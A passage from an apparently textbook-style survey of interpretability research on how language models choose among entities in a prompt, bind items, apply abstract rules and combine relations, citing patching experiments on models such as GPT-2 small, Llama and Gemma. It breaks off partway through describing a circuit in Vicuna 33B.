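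## Choosing among entities named in the prompt

A head that copies names from the prompt could continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with either "Mary" or "John", so the model needs more than copying to choose between them. It can rule out "John" because that name occurs twice. Copying is also not enough to continue "The apple is in box A, the pear is in box B. Box B contains" with "pear", since "apple" is in the prompt too. Here the model has to use the pairing of objects and boxes, which exists only in this prompt.

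### Suppressing the repeated name

Researchers call the first task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small that excludes the repeated name and outputs the other. Its 26 attention heads fall into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to | Effect of its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | First "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
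| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of the name it attends to |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
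| Backup name-mover | 8 | "to" | Varies | Takes over when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find the three heads that did most to raise the logit difference directly. These name movers put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average. To check that the heads copy names in general, the team passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers lower the logits of the names they attend to, perhaps because hedging limits the model's loss when it is wrong.

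The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) control where the name movers attend. They are the inhibition heads from the earlier example of Q-composition. When Wang and colleagues patched the path from these heads to the name movers' queries, attention shifted from "Mary" to the first "John".

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", where the duplicate-token and induction heads have written their output. The induction heads use the previous-token heads' output to find "went", which ordinary induction would promote as the next word. The S-inhibition heads instead read the induction heads' output through their value matrices and use it to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads encode this location. Two of the four induction heads also passed the usual tests of prefix matching and copying on random tokens, so those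 tests do not measure everything that later heads do with an induction head's output.

### A name or a location

An S-inhibition head could reduce the name movers' attention to the word "John" (a token signal) or to the position where "John" first occurred (a position signal). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. For instance, swapping the first two names reverses the position signal but leaves the token signal unchanged. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

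| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three token signals. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal, and reversing it alone makes the model prefer "John". The position signal comes mostly from the duplicate-token and induction heads. It seems to encode the distance between the two mentions of "John", since patching from sentences with a longer opening made no difference.

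*Talking Heads* used this signal to direct the model's attention in prompts that list several objects. Adjusting three components of the inhibition heads' output could make a mover head attend to a chosen object, but adjusting only one could not. With the best settings, the model was about as accurate on a list as it normally was on a list half as long. This suggests that GPT-2 small's trouble with long lists comes at least partly from selecting the item, not from copying it.

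### Backup heads and doubled names

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers classed the eight with the largest effects as backups. Before the removal, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two favoured "John". The researchers suspected that this self-repair comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but did not test this.

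The 26 heads alone reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference, though a circuit can be highly faithful without being complete or minimal. The explanation also leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any single MLP layer except the first had little effect, but removing all the later ones together made the model fail.

If the model works by ruling out repeated names, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives Mary something. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell to 1.23, and the model ranked "John" higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John instead of Mary did not have this effect.

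The model was still right in most cases, and the circuit on its own did even better. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traces the circuit's advantage partly to one S-inhibition head, 8.6, which attends about equally to the second mentions of the two names in the full model but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. Removing the rest of the model therefore changes how the remaining heads behave, so good performance by an isolated circuit does not prove that the full model works the same way.

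### The same task in larger models

Evidence from larger models supports the general route more than the exact set of heads. In GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads with large direct effects, but not all of them attended to the names. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) screened three small open models for heads with the expected attention patterns. Pythia 1B had one dominant name-mover candidate, with a selectivity score of about 20. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, the top scores were 4 and 8, and the pattern was spread over several heads. An attention pattern alone does not show that a head affects the answer.

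*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for subspaces of the activations that control the answer, without identifying heads. In all six models tested (three sizes of GPT-2, plus Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models), reversing a subspace at the final position made the model choose the wrong name. The paper also tested removing subspaces at the second mention of the subject and at the final position. In five of the models, removing either one alone left a score of at least 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while removing both lowered it to 0.55 or less. Both positions also matter in GPT-2 small's circuit, but these results do not show that larger models use the same kinds of head to connect them.

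### Binding IDs

In the box example, the model has to represent that the pear belongs with box B, which researchers call binding. Ruling out a repeated name does not help because neither object is repeated, and literal induction fails because the token after the earlier "box B" is a full stop.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models attach a shared label, a binding ID, to the members of each pair. They mainly studied LLaMA 30B, using prompts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. If $e$ is a person, $a$ is a country and $k$ is the number of the pair, the vectors at their positions are

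$$x_e = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad x_a = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The first term identifies the person or country, and the second is the binding ID. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose ID matches Bob's.

This hypothesis makes three predictions, which Feng and Steinhardt tested by changing the stored activations at all layers:

- Replacing the activations at "France" with those of the first country in another prompt should give Alice the new country, because both countries carry the first ID. It did.
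- Exchanging the position encodings of the two people should not matter, because the IDs stay attached to them. It made almost no difference. Exchanging those of the countries had a small effect, which Feng and Steinhardt attribute to a general preference for later answers.
- Exchanging the IDs themselves should exchange the answers.

The third test used the difference between the representations of the first and second countries, averaged over 500 samples so that the countries cancelled out and only the difference between their IDs remained. This vector was added to the first country's representation and subtracted from the second's, and the same was done for people. The table shows accuracy measured against the original prompt, adjusted for the model's general preference for certain answers.

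| IDs exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the strongest evidence that only the match between IDs matters, because two changes that each ruin the answers on their own cancel out when combined. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

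The IDs are also fairly general. In prompts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the ID vectors with ones from a task about coloured shapes, and the model still got 71% right, compared with 88% with the original vectors and 33% by chance. Accuracy was only 47% with vectors from a task with longer answers, taken from biographies. The interventions worked better in larger Pythia and LLaMA models. Binding IDs are not universal, though, because one question-answering task was solved with a different mechanism.

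### A circuit for tracking boxes

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the attention heads that retrieve bound items. Their prompts put seven objects in seven boxes and asked what one box contained. Llama 7B answered correctly 66% of the time, against 14% by chance. A circuit of 72 heads matched this accuracy on its own, with the MLP layers left in place. Its heads work in four stages:

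1. At the first mention of the box in question, structure readers gather information from its clause.
2. At the second mention, in the question, position detectors attend back to the first and pick up where the clause comes in the list.
3. At the final token, position transmitters read this from the second mention.
4. Value fetchers, also at the final token, use it in their queries to attend to the object and raise its logit.

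As in GPT-2 small, the last heads in this circuit copy whatever they attend to, and earlier heads determine what they attend to. The earlier heads here direct attention to the right answer, whereas the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small direct it away from the wrong one.

To find out what each group carries, Prakash and colleagues patched its outputs from one prompt into another. The receiving prompt puts a document in box X, a pot in Y and a cross in Z, and asks about X. The source prompt puts a book in box A, a cup in B and a computer in C. Its question varies with the hypothesis:

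| Source prompt asks about | Information that the heads might carry | Answer if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Box B | The object | "cup" |
| Box Y | The box's label | "pot" |
| Box C | The position in the list | "cross" |

The value fetchers carried information about the object, while the position detectors and transmitters mainly carried information about the position. None of the three tests showed what the structure readers carry, so their name is based on their attention patterns.

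The circuit also remained after further training. Goat-7B, a version of Llama 7B trained further on arithmetic, reached 82% on the box task, and the original 72 heads alone reached 73%. Prakash and colleagues ran both models on the same prompts and copied the value fetchers' outputs from Goat-7B into Llama 7B. This raised Llama 7B's accuracy to Goat-7B's level, so the extra training seems to have improved an existing mechanism.

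#### When the contents change

When CodeLlama 13B reads changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1", it seems to gather the relevant information only once it reaches the question, instead of updating a record of every box as it reads. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with linear probes in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* From the vector at the final token, probes could tell whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%). Probes for which box held each mentioned object stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%).

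For objects added later, the model used the same four stages as for the original contents, but with mostly different heads in the first two. When an object was removed, the model instead marked it with a tag that suppressed it as an answer for every box, not just the one it left. Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict new kinds of error, which they then observed. Cancelling the tag partly fixed these errors.

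### Three ways to retrieve a bound item

Binding IDs and the box circuit both depend on order. The first pair gets the first ID, which it keeps even if someone later changes its position encoding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that order alone works well for short lists but becomes unreliable in the middle of long ones, where models also use two other signals:

- The positional mechanism finds the answer by its clause's place in the list.
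- The lexical mechanism finds the clause that contains the word in the question.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself.

The third mechanism is needed because "pie" comes after "Ann" in "Ann loves pie", so the position of "Ann" cannot contain information about "pie". To answer "Who loves pie?", the model can store a pointer to "Ann" at the position of "pie" and follow it back.

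In an ordinary prompt, all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of prompts like this one, which states what four people love:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving prompt | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |
| Source prompt | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |

The researchers copied the residual stream vector at the final token from the source prompt into the receiving prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. If the copied vector carries a position ("second"), the model should answer "jam". If it carries the word "Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it carries a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the copied vector has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

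The model could also have output "pie" because the vector already contained the answer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the source prompt with "cod", which does not occur in the receiving prompt. The model did not output "cod" when they patched the same layer, but it did when they patched the next one. At the earlier layer, the vector must therefore contain a pointer that works only if its target is in the prompt.

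The tests covered nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With 20 clauses, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma 2 2B, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring clauses. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer came last in its clause, and the reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first.

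Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals in a formula for the score of the answer in clause $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

The three mechanisms point to clauses $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$, so it also supports nearby clauses. Its width depends on $i_P$, and the weights of the other two terms depend on $i_L$ and $i_R$. The table shows how closely versions of this formula matched Gemma 2 2B's average output after patching, on prompts with three items per clause. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

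| Signals included | Answer first in clause | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal score for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

An account based only on exact position did no better than one that treated every clause equally. The test is deliberately hard, since patching forces the three signals to conflict. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal indicate the same answer as one of the others, the model consistently gave that answer.

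Adding filler sentences between the clauses weakened the lexical signal and blurred the positional one. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. This might help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

#### Moving the question to another fact

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tested the positional signal more directly. Zhou measured how the vector at the end of a question changes when the question switches from the first fact in a list to the second, and averaged this change over many lists. Zhou then added the average to the vector at the end of a question about a new list. If the new list begins with Petra eating buckwheat and Freya eating amaranth, the model should now answer a question about Petra with "amaranth".

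Across all switches between facts in four-fact lists, this produced the intended answer in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5 7B, 54% in Gemma 3 4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B. Using the exact change from the new list succeeded in 92–97% of cases. Random vectors almost never worked. The method also worked in models with up to 32 billion parameters. It worked best for the first fact and less well towards the middle, much as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found.

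The order of the facts matters, not the order of the names. For example, if Alice and Bob eat the apple and Carol eats the pear, Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the vector for the question was closer to the typical vector for the fact's position in the list than to the typical vector for the name's position.

Zhou concludes that models find a stated fact by its order rather than by the name in the question. The evidence is strong for Qwen and short lists. Success rates are lower in Gemma and Llama, so other signals may play a larger role in those models. Zhou also acknowledges that models use lexical and reflexive retrieval as well on long lists.

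The use of order develops during training. After 5 billion tokens, OLMo-2 7B seemed to represent questions by the person named. By 42 billion tokens it had switched to representing them by the order of the facts, although it still answered only half the questions correctly.

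## Rules that hold for arbitrary tokens

The lines "cat pen cat" and "sun red sun" follow the ABA rule, in which the third item repeats the first. If the next line begins "hat fox", it should end with "hat". Under the ABB rule, as in "cat pen pen" and "sun red red", it should end with "fox". The words are arbitrary, so a model has to infer the rule from the pattern of repetition within each line. Ordinary induction does not help, because an induction head looks for an earlier copy of the current token, and "fox" has not appeared before. Psychologists have used these patterns to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants.

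Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that solve this task in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers with 64 heads each. They tested the model on 2,000 prompts of random tokens, each with two complete examples and an unfinished third, and it was right 95% of the time. In these prompts a caret separates the items, so the last token is a caret instead of "fox". Literal induction still fails because, with the ABA words above, the carets come before "pen", "cat", "red", "sun" and "fox", but never before "hat".

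### From tokens to roles and back

Yang and colleagues propose that the model translates the tokens into abstract variables, works out which variable comes next, and translates that variable back into a token. An abstract variable is an internal representation of the role a token plays in a pattern, whatever the token is. Here the roles are A and B. Three kinds of attention head do the work:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, act at the third item of each example. At the second "cat", the query matches the key at the first "cat" because the tokens are the same. An ordinary copying head would then write "cat". A symbol abstraction head instead writes where in the line the match was, which is enough to mark the third item as an A.
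2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, act at the final position. They attend to the third items of the earlier lines, read the variable there, and predict that the next item is also an A.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, use the predicted variable in their queries. They attend to the token that plays A in the unfinished line, "hat", and raise its logit.

The last step works only if the vector at "hat" also carries the label A. Yang and colleagues assume that the model attaches this label the same way it attaches a binding ID.

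### Separating a token from its role

In "cat pen cat", the last item is both the word "cat" and an A in the pattern ABA. Yang and colleagues tested which of the two an attention head represents by patching activations between prompts that differ in only one of them.

| | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving prompt | cat pen cat / sun red sun / hat fox | "hat", in role A |
| Source with different roles | pen cat cat / red sun sun / fox hat | "hat", in role B |
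| Source with a different answer | cat pen cat / sun red sun / fox hat | "fox", in role A |

The first source prompt has the same third items and the same answer as the receiving prompt, but these words fill the role of B. Patching in an activation that represents only the word should therefore change nothing. If the activation represents the role, the model should complete the receiving prompt with that prompt's B, "fox". The second source prompt keeps the rule and changes the answer. The model should then answer "fox" only if the activation represents the word.

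In both cases, the score is how much the patch raises the logit of "fox" relative to that of "hat". Symbol abstraction heads are those with significant scores for the pair whose roles differ, when the patch is at the third items. Symbolic induction heads have significant scores for the same pair when the patch is at the final position, and retrieval heads have significant scores for the other pair at that position. Only a small share of heads passed each test, and the three kinds appeared across the layers in the predicted order.

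These heads are also necessary for the task. When Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, it reached zero only after almost all of the model's 5,120 heads were gone.

The attention patterns also fit the account. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples. At the final position, symbolic induction heads attended to the third items of the earlier lines, and retrieval heads attended to the token the model should repeat. The first two patterns were sharper in the second example than in the first.

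### What the heads represent

Yang and colleagues also compared each head's outputs across prompts. The outputs should be similar whenever the role is the same if the head represents roles, or whenever the token is the same if it represents tokens. The table shows how strongly the observed similarities correlated with each prediction.

| Outputs of | Same role | Same token |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | 0.56 | 0.24 |
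| Symbolic induction heads | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads | 0.11 | 0.35 |

Symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads mainly represent roles, while retrieval heads mainly represent tokens. The similarity patterns for the first two kinds also show traces of token identity, but a linear probe could still read the role from either kind with about 98% accuracy on prompts that shared no tokens with its training data. Part of each output therefore represents the role in the same way for every token.

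The queries and keys match the account less closely. A symbol abstraction head should recognise when two tokens are the same, so both its queries and its keys should represent tokens. The queries correlated somewhat more with tokens than with roles (0.41 against 0.30), but the keys correlated much more with roles than with tokens (0.62 against 0.22).

Symbolic induction heads seem to find the same position in earlier lines and read the role stored there, which is less like ordinary induction than their name suggests. An ordinary induction head finds the right place by the token before it, so a close symbolic counterpart would use the variable before it. ABA and ABB prompts cannot test this, so Yang and colleagues used four-item rules such as AABA and ABCB. The heads' queries and keys correlated more strongly with an item's position in the line (0.63 and 0.73) than with the preceding variable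 (0.33 and 0.29).

### Relation to other heads

In the model and task that Yang and colleagues studied, symbolic induction heads are mostly different from the induction heads that copy literal sequences. The correlation between a head's symbolic induction score and its prefix-matching score was only 0.13 in the first version of their paper and 0.11 in the extended version, which used more prompts. Olsson and colleagues had earlier found that some heads that copy literal sequences also match more abstract patterns, which raised the possibility that the two kinds of head were the same.

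Symbolic induction scores correlated much more strongly with function-vector scores, at 0.82 in the first version of the paper and 0.86 in the extended one. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because both scores measure the effect of patching a head's output at the final position on ABA and ABB prompts. Function-vector scores computed at the third item of each example instead correlated with symbol abstraction scores (0.47) and hardly at all with symbolic induction scores (0.06). This suggests that symbol abstraction heads represent the task within each example, and symbolic induction heads combine these representations across examples.

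### Other models and tasks

The extended version covers 13 models from four families. With ten examples, the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were nearly perfect, and all had the three kinds of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly, although they had symbolic induction and retrieval heads. They had very few symbol abstraction heads for the ABA rule and none for ABB. Model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma 2 model, which succeeded, has about 2 billion.

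Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in Llama 3.1 70B on two other tasks. In one, the last letter of a string moves one step along the alphabet ("i j k" becomes "i j l"), so the model cannot answer just by repeating a token. The MLP layers had most of their effect after the retrieval heads, which suggests that the model first retrieves the letter and then changes it to the next one.

The other task used synonyms and antonyms. A general system for handling symbols should use much the same heads for every relation. The heads' symbolic induction scores correlated at 0.54 between ABA and ABB, but at −0.63 between synonyms and antonyms, so heads that mattered for synonyms tended not to matter for antonyms. The order of the stages carries over between tasks better than the particular heads do.

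### How far this is symbol processing

Yang and colleagues define symbol processing by two properties, invariance and indirection. Invariance means a variable has the same representation whatever token fills it, and indirection means the variable points to content stored elsewhere.

The evidence for indirection is good, because the model represents "A" before it retrieves "hat", and the paired prompts can change one without the other. Indirection is not unique to this circuit. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes that the subspace in which an ordinary induction circuit stores the previous token works rather like a variable in a symbolic program, but in the ABA circuit the stored content is itself a role, which depends on how several tokens are related.

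Only part of the heads' output is invariant to the specific tokens. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues suggested that the model approximates symbolic computation, and that the leftover token information might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. They did not test this explanation. They did find that the similarity patterns matched the roles better when the model answered correctly. For symbolic induction heads, the correlation was 0.63 on correct answers and 0.49 on errors.

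### How training produces abstract variables

*Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract template and continue it. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked which conditions make this happen. They trained networks from scratch on prompts with one complete example and two tokens of a second.

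A transformer with the dimensions of GPT-2 small developed three symbol abstraction heads, which passed the same kinds of patching, attention and similarity tests. The size and architecture of GPT-2 small therefore do not prevent these heads from forming, which suggests that it has so few because of its training data.

The trained model applies the rule differently from Llama, without symbolic induction or retrieval heads. At the final position, the residual stream contains both "hat" and "fox", one in a subspace for A and the other in a subspace for B. Later layers rotate these subspaces for one rule but not the other, so that the right token is in the subspace that determines the model's answer.

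Li and Webb tested this with linear probes trained on one rule and applied to the other. In ABA prompts, the token in role A is also the answer, so a probe could learn to detect either, but in ABB prompts the answer is the token in role B. The probes tracked the role perfectly in layers 0 to 4 and the answer perfectly from layer 7 onward. This shows that the representation changes from encoding roles to encoding answers, but Li and Webb did not intervene on the rotation.

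#### Flip rates

To compare many networks, Li and Webb measured how easily they could switch a model from one rule to the other. They averaged the residual stream at the third item over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts that used the same tokens. In a new ABA prompt, they then replaced one average with the other at every layer $\ell$:

$$z_\ell \leftarrow z_\ell - \bar{z}_\ell^{\text{ABA}} + \bar{z}_\ell^{\text{ABB}}$$

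The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives the other rule's answer. A high rate means the model's answer depends on a representation of the role that is much the same for all tokens.

| What varied in training | Less diverse | More diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Number of distinct tokens | 50: 0%; 100: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
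| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Tokens tied to a single role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The first row is the least surprising, because models trained on very few examples did not generalise at all. The last three rows include models that answered new prompts correctly with a flip rate close to zero, so success on the task does not guarantee that a model uses abstract variables. Such models can fail when the shortcut stops working. With 100 distinct tokens, models that had always seen certain tokens as A and others as B did badly when the test reversed those roles, though models with a much larger vocabulary handled the reversal.

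Diversity partly affects how soon the mechanism forms. Li and Webb measured flip rates for different vocabularies when accuracy first reached 95%. With 50 or 100 tokens, the rate rose sharply after much more training. A two-layer model trained with 50 tokens already had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy levelled off, compared with 0% for the twelve-layer model. They suggest that the smaller model has too little capacity for the statistical shortcut.

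The architecture mattered much less. The flip rate stayed at 100% when each position had its own MLP weights, and when queries, keys and values all came from the same matrix. It was about 90% when a small network replaced the dot product between queries and keys. An MLP with no attention had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to reach full accuracy.

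The result for the plain MLP is less specific because this network has no separate vector for each position, so Li and Webb had to apply the change to its whole hidden state. The flip rate shows that the network represents the rule in a way that transfers between tokens, but it doesn't show that the network labels the third item the way a transformer does. How the network carries out the computation is still unknown.

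Li and Webb found a similar pattern on a task that requires matching people with their attributes. Exchanging binding IDs flipped 100% of answers when tokens could play either role in training and 44% when every token had a fixed role. With only five distinct tokens the flip rate was 23%, but with a large vocabulary both the transformer and the plain MLP reached 100%. Each of these networks was trained on only one artificial task, so we can infer little from the thresholds about how much variety a language model needs.

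### More examples strengthen the circuit

Llama 3.1 70B needs only two examples, but smaller models improve more gradually. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used this gradual improvement to test whether extra examples bring new heads into the circuit or strengthen the ones already there. Gemma 2 2B completed about 17% of ABA prompts correctly after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten.

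Mostly the same heads were important regardless of the number of examples. With the ABB rule, the score of the strongest symbolic induction head rose from 0.9 after one example to 7.4 after ten. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. Qwen 3 4B fits less well. The score of its strongest symbolic induction head rose from 2.2 after one example to 3.5 after two, then fell to 1.7 after ten, while other heads became more important.

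Wessel then copied the heads' outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one example or none. The table shows accuracy on the ABA rule.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| No examples, patched | 56.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% |
| One example | 16.5% | 59.5% | 27.0% |
| One example, all stages patched | 87.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| One example, only symbolic induction heads patched | 70.5% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
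| The same, from a prompt with different tokens | 54.0% | 83.0% | 56.0% |

Retrieval heads carry the answer itself, so patching them can supply the answer directly. The last row avoids this problem because the two prompts have no tokens in common. In Llama, the symbolic induction heads' outputs worked just as well with different tokens. In Gemma and Qwen, changing the tokens removed a third to a half of the improvement, consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that the variables are only partly independent of the tokens.

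Function vectors also depend on this circuit. Wessel added a function vector for the ABA rule to Gemma on prompts without examples, which raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. Removing the symbolic induction heads lowered accuracy to 65%, and removing the retrieval heads lowered it to 13%. The vector can therefore replace much of the second stage, but the model still needs the third stage to turn the role into a token.

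Wessel concludes that the circuit is in the weights before the model reads any examples, and that the examples supply its input. The patching results support this for the later stages. The function-vector result is weaker evidence of how the model normally works, because Wessel multiplied the vector by 25. At its original size, the vector raised accuracy to only 2%.

### Answering directly and reasoning in writing

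All the experiments so far required an immediate answer. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) also let models reason in writing first. They studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The model sees two sample images that share a made-up name and a pattern, such as small, large, small. It then chooses which of two new images has the same name. One has the same pattern with new objects, and the other reuses the sample objects but breaks the pattern.

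Larger models within a family usually chose the pattern more often. In Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, early layers grouped the images by their objects and later layers grouped them by their pattern. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made some weaker models choose the pattern more often. GPT-5.4-mini chose it 32% of the time when answering directly and 83% after reasoning.

Minegishi and colleagues used patching to find the heads in Gemma 4 26B that contributed most to its choosing the pattern, then set their outputs to zero. The table shows how often the model chose the pattern in 60 judgements per condition.

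| Heads removed | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The strongest | 87% | 100% |
| The three strongest | 50% | 100% |

With two options, chance accuracy is 50%. The direct answers depended on these three heads, but the answers after written reasoning did not. The table has no comparison with random heads. However, in a separate test on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, removing these three heads reduced accuracy more than removing three random ones.

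It is less clear whether the heads represent the relation. Minegishi and colleagues found them by patching between prompts with the two options swapped, which changed the right answer from "A" to "B" but kept the pattern the same. This resembles the prompt pair that Yang and colleagues use to identify retrieval heads. The strongest head is also in one of the last layers, so it may carry the choice to the output after earlier components have compared the patterns.

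Written reasoning could compensate for the missing heads because each new token starts another forward pass that can read the text so far. In their written reasoning, the models describe the pattern the samples share and then check the two options against it. Once a model has written the right option, it can copy it. Minegishi and colleagues did not trace the components involved.

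## Combining two relations in one answer

To complete "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of" with "animal", a model has to combine a relation from the prompt (Mary has a dog) with one from its weights (a dog is a kind of animal). Ni and colleagues built a benchmark of such tasks, Generalized Associative Recall (GAR), and traced how one model solves some of them. Other researchers study questions that combine two stored facts, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Models often store both facts and still give the wrong answer.

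### The relational loop

Four links connect the items in the example:

- The second "Mary" is the same as the first.
- The first "Mary" has the dog.
- A dog is a kind of animal.
- The second "Mary" has the kind of thing that the answer names.

Together, the four links lead from the second "Mary" through the first "Mary", "dog" and "animal" back to the second "Mary". Ni and colleagues call this path a relational loop and argue that it makes the answer predictable. The first link, which finds the right pair, is the lookup relation, and the third, which leads to the answer, is the retrieval relation. The other two links come from the sentences' grammar.

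The loop keeps its shape when the relations change:

| Last sentence | Lookup | Retrieval | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| So Mary has a | same | same | dog |
| So Mary has a kind of | same | kind of | animal |
| So the girl has a | is a | same | dog |
| So the girl has a kind of | is a | kind of | animal |

The first row, with "same" twice, requires only copying. The last row requires stored knowledge twice, once to connect "girl" with "Mary" and once to connect "dog" with "animal".

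Some tasks add a negation. The model should complete "So Mary doesn't have a kind of" with "fruit", which requires excluding Mary's pair and using the other one. Ni and colleagues point out that the sentence about Mary and John in the store has the same structure, since the answer is the name left after removing the repeated one.

GAR contains 384 tasks, half of which involve supplying a missing word and half judging whether a complete statement is true. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 averaged 71.5%, but it scored below 40% when a task combined two relations other than "same" with a negation. Ni and colleagues read 100 of its wrong answers on the missing-word tasks. In 79, GPT-4 had applied the right retrieval relation to the wrong item, for example answering "fruit" instead of "animal". The other 21 were synonyms such as "pet", so the score slightly understates what GPT-4 could do. The models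 tested are now several generations old.

Ni and colleagues also compared the hardest tasks with simpler ones that test the same skills separately. The gap between the two was 43% in Vicuna 7B, 44% in Vicuna 33B and 50% in Llama 3 70B. The Vicuna models are Llama models further trained on conversations, and Ni and colleagues conclude that the gap grows with scale in the Llama family. The evidence is weak, because the only clear increase comes with a change of model generation, and GPT-4's gap was 43%, the same as Vicuna 7B's.

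### The circuit in Vicuna 33B

Vicuna 33B has 60 layers with 52 heads each. Ni and colleagues chose eight tasks that it solved well and worked backwards from the output with attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching at much lower cost. For tasks like the one about Mary's dog, the main path has four steps:

1. At the second "Mary", induction heads attend to "dog" and copy information about it to that position. They are looser than ordinary induction heads, because they look for the word that belongs grammatically with the earlier "Mary" and not simply for the next token.
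2. Other heads move this information to the final position.
3. Pre-predicting heads use it to attend from the final position to "dog".
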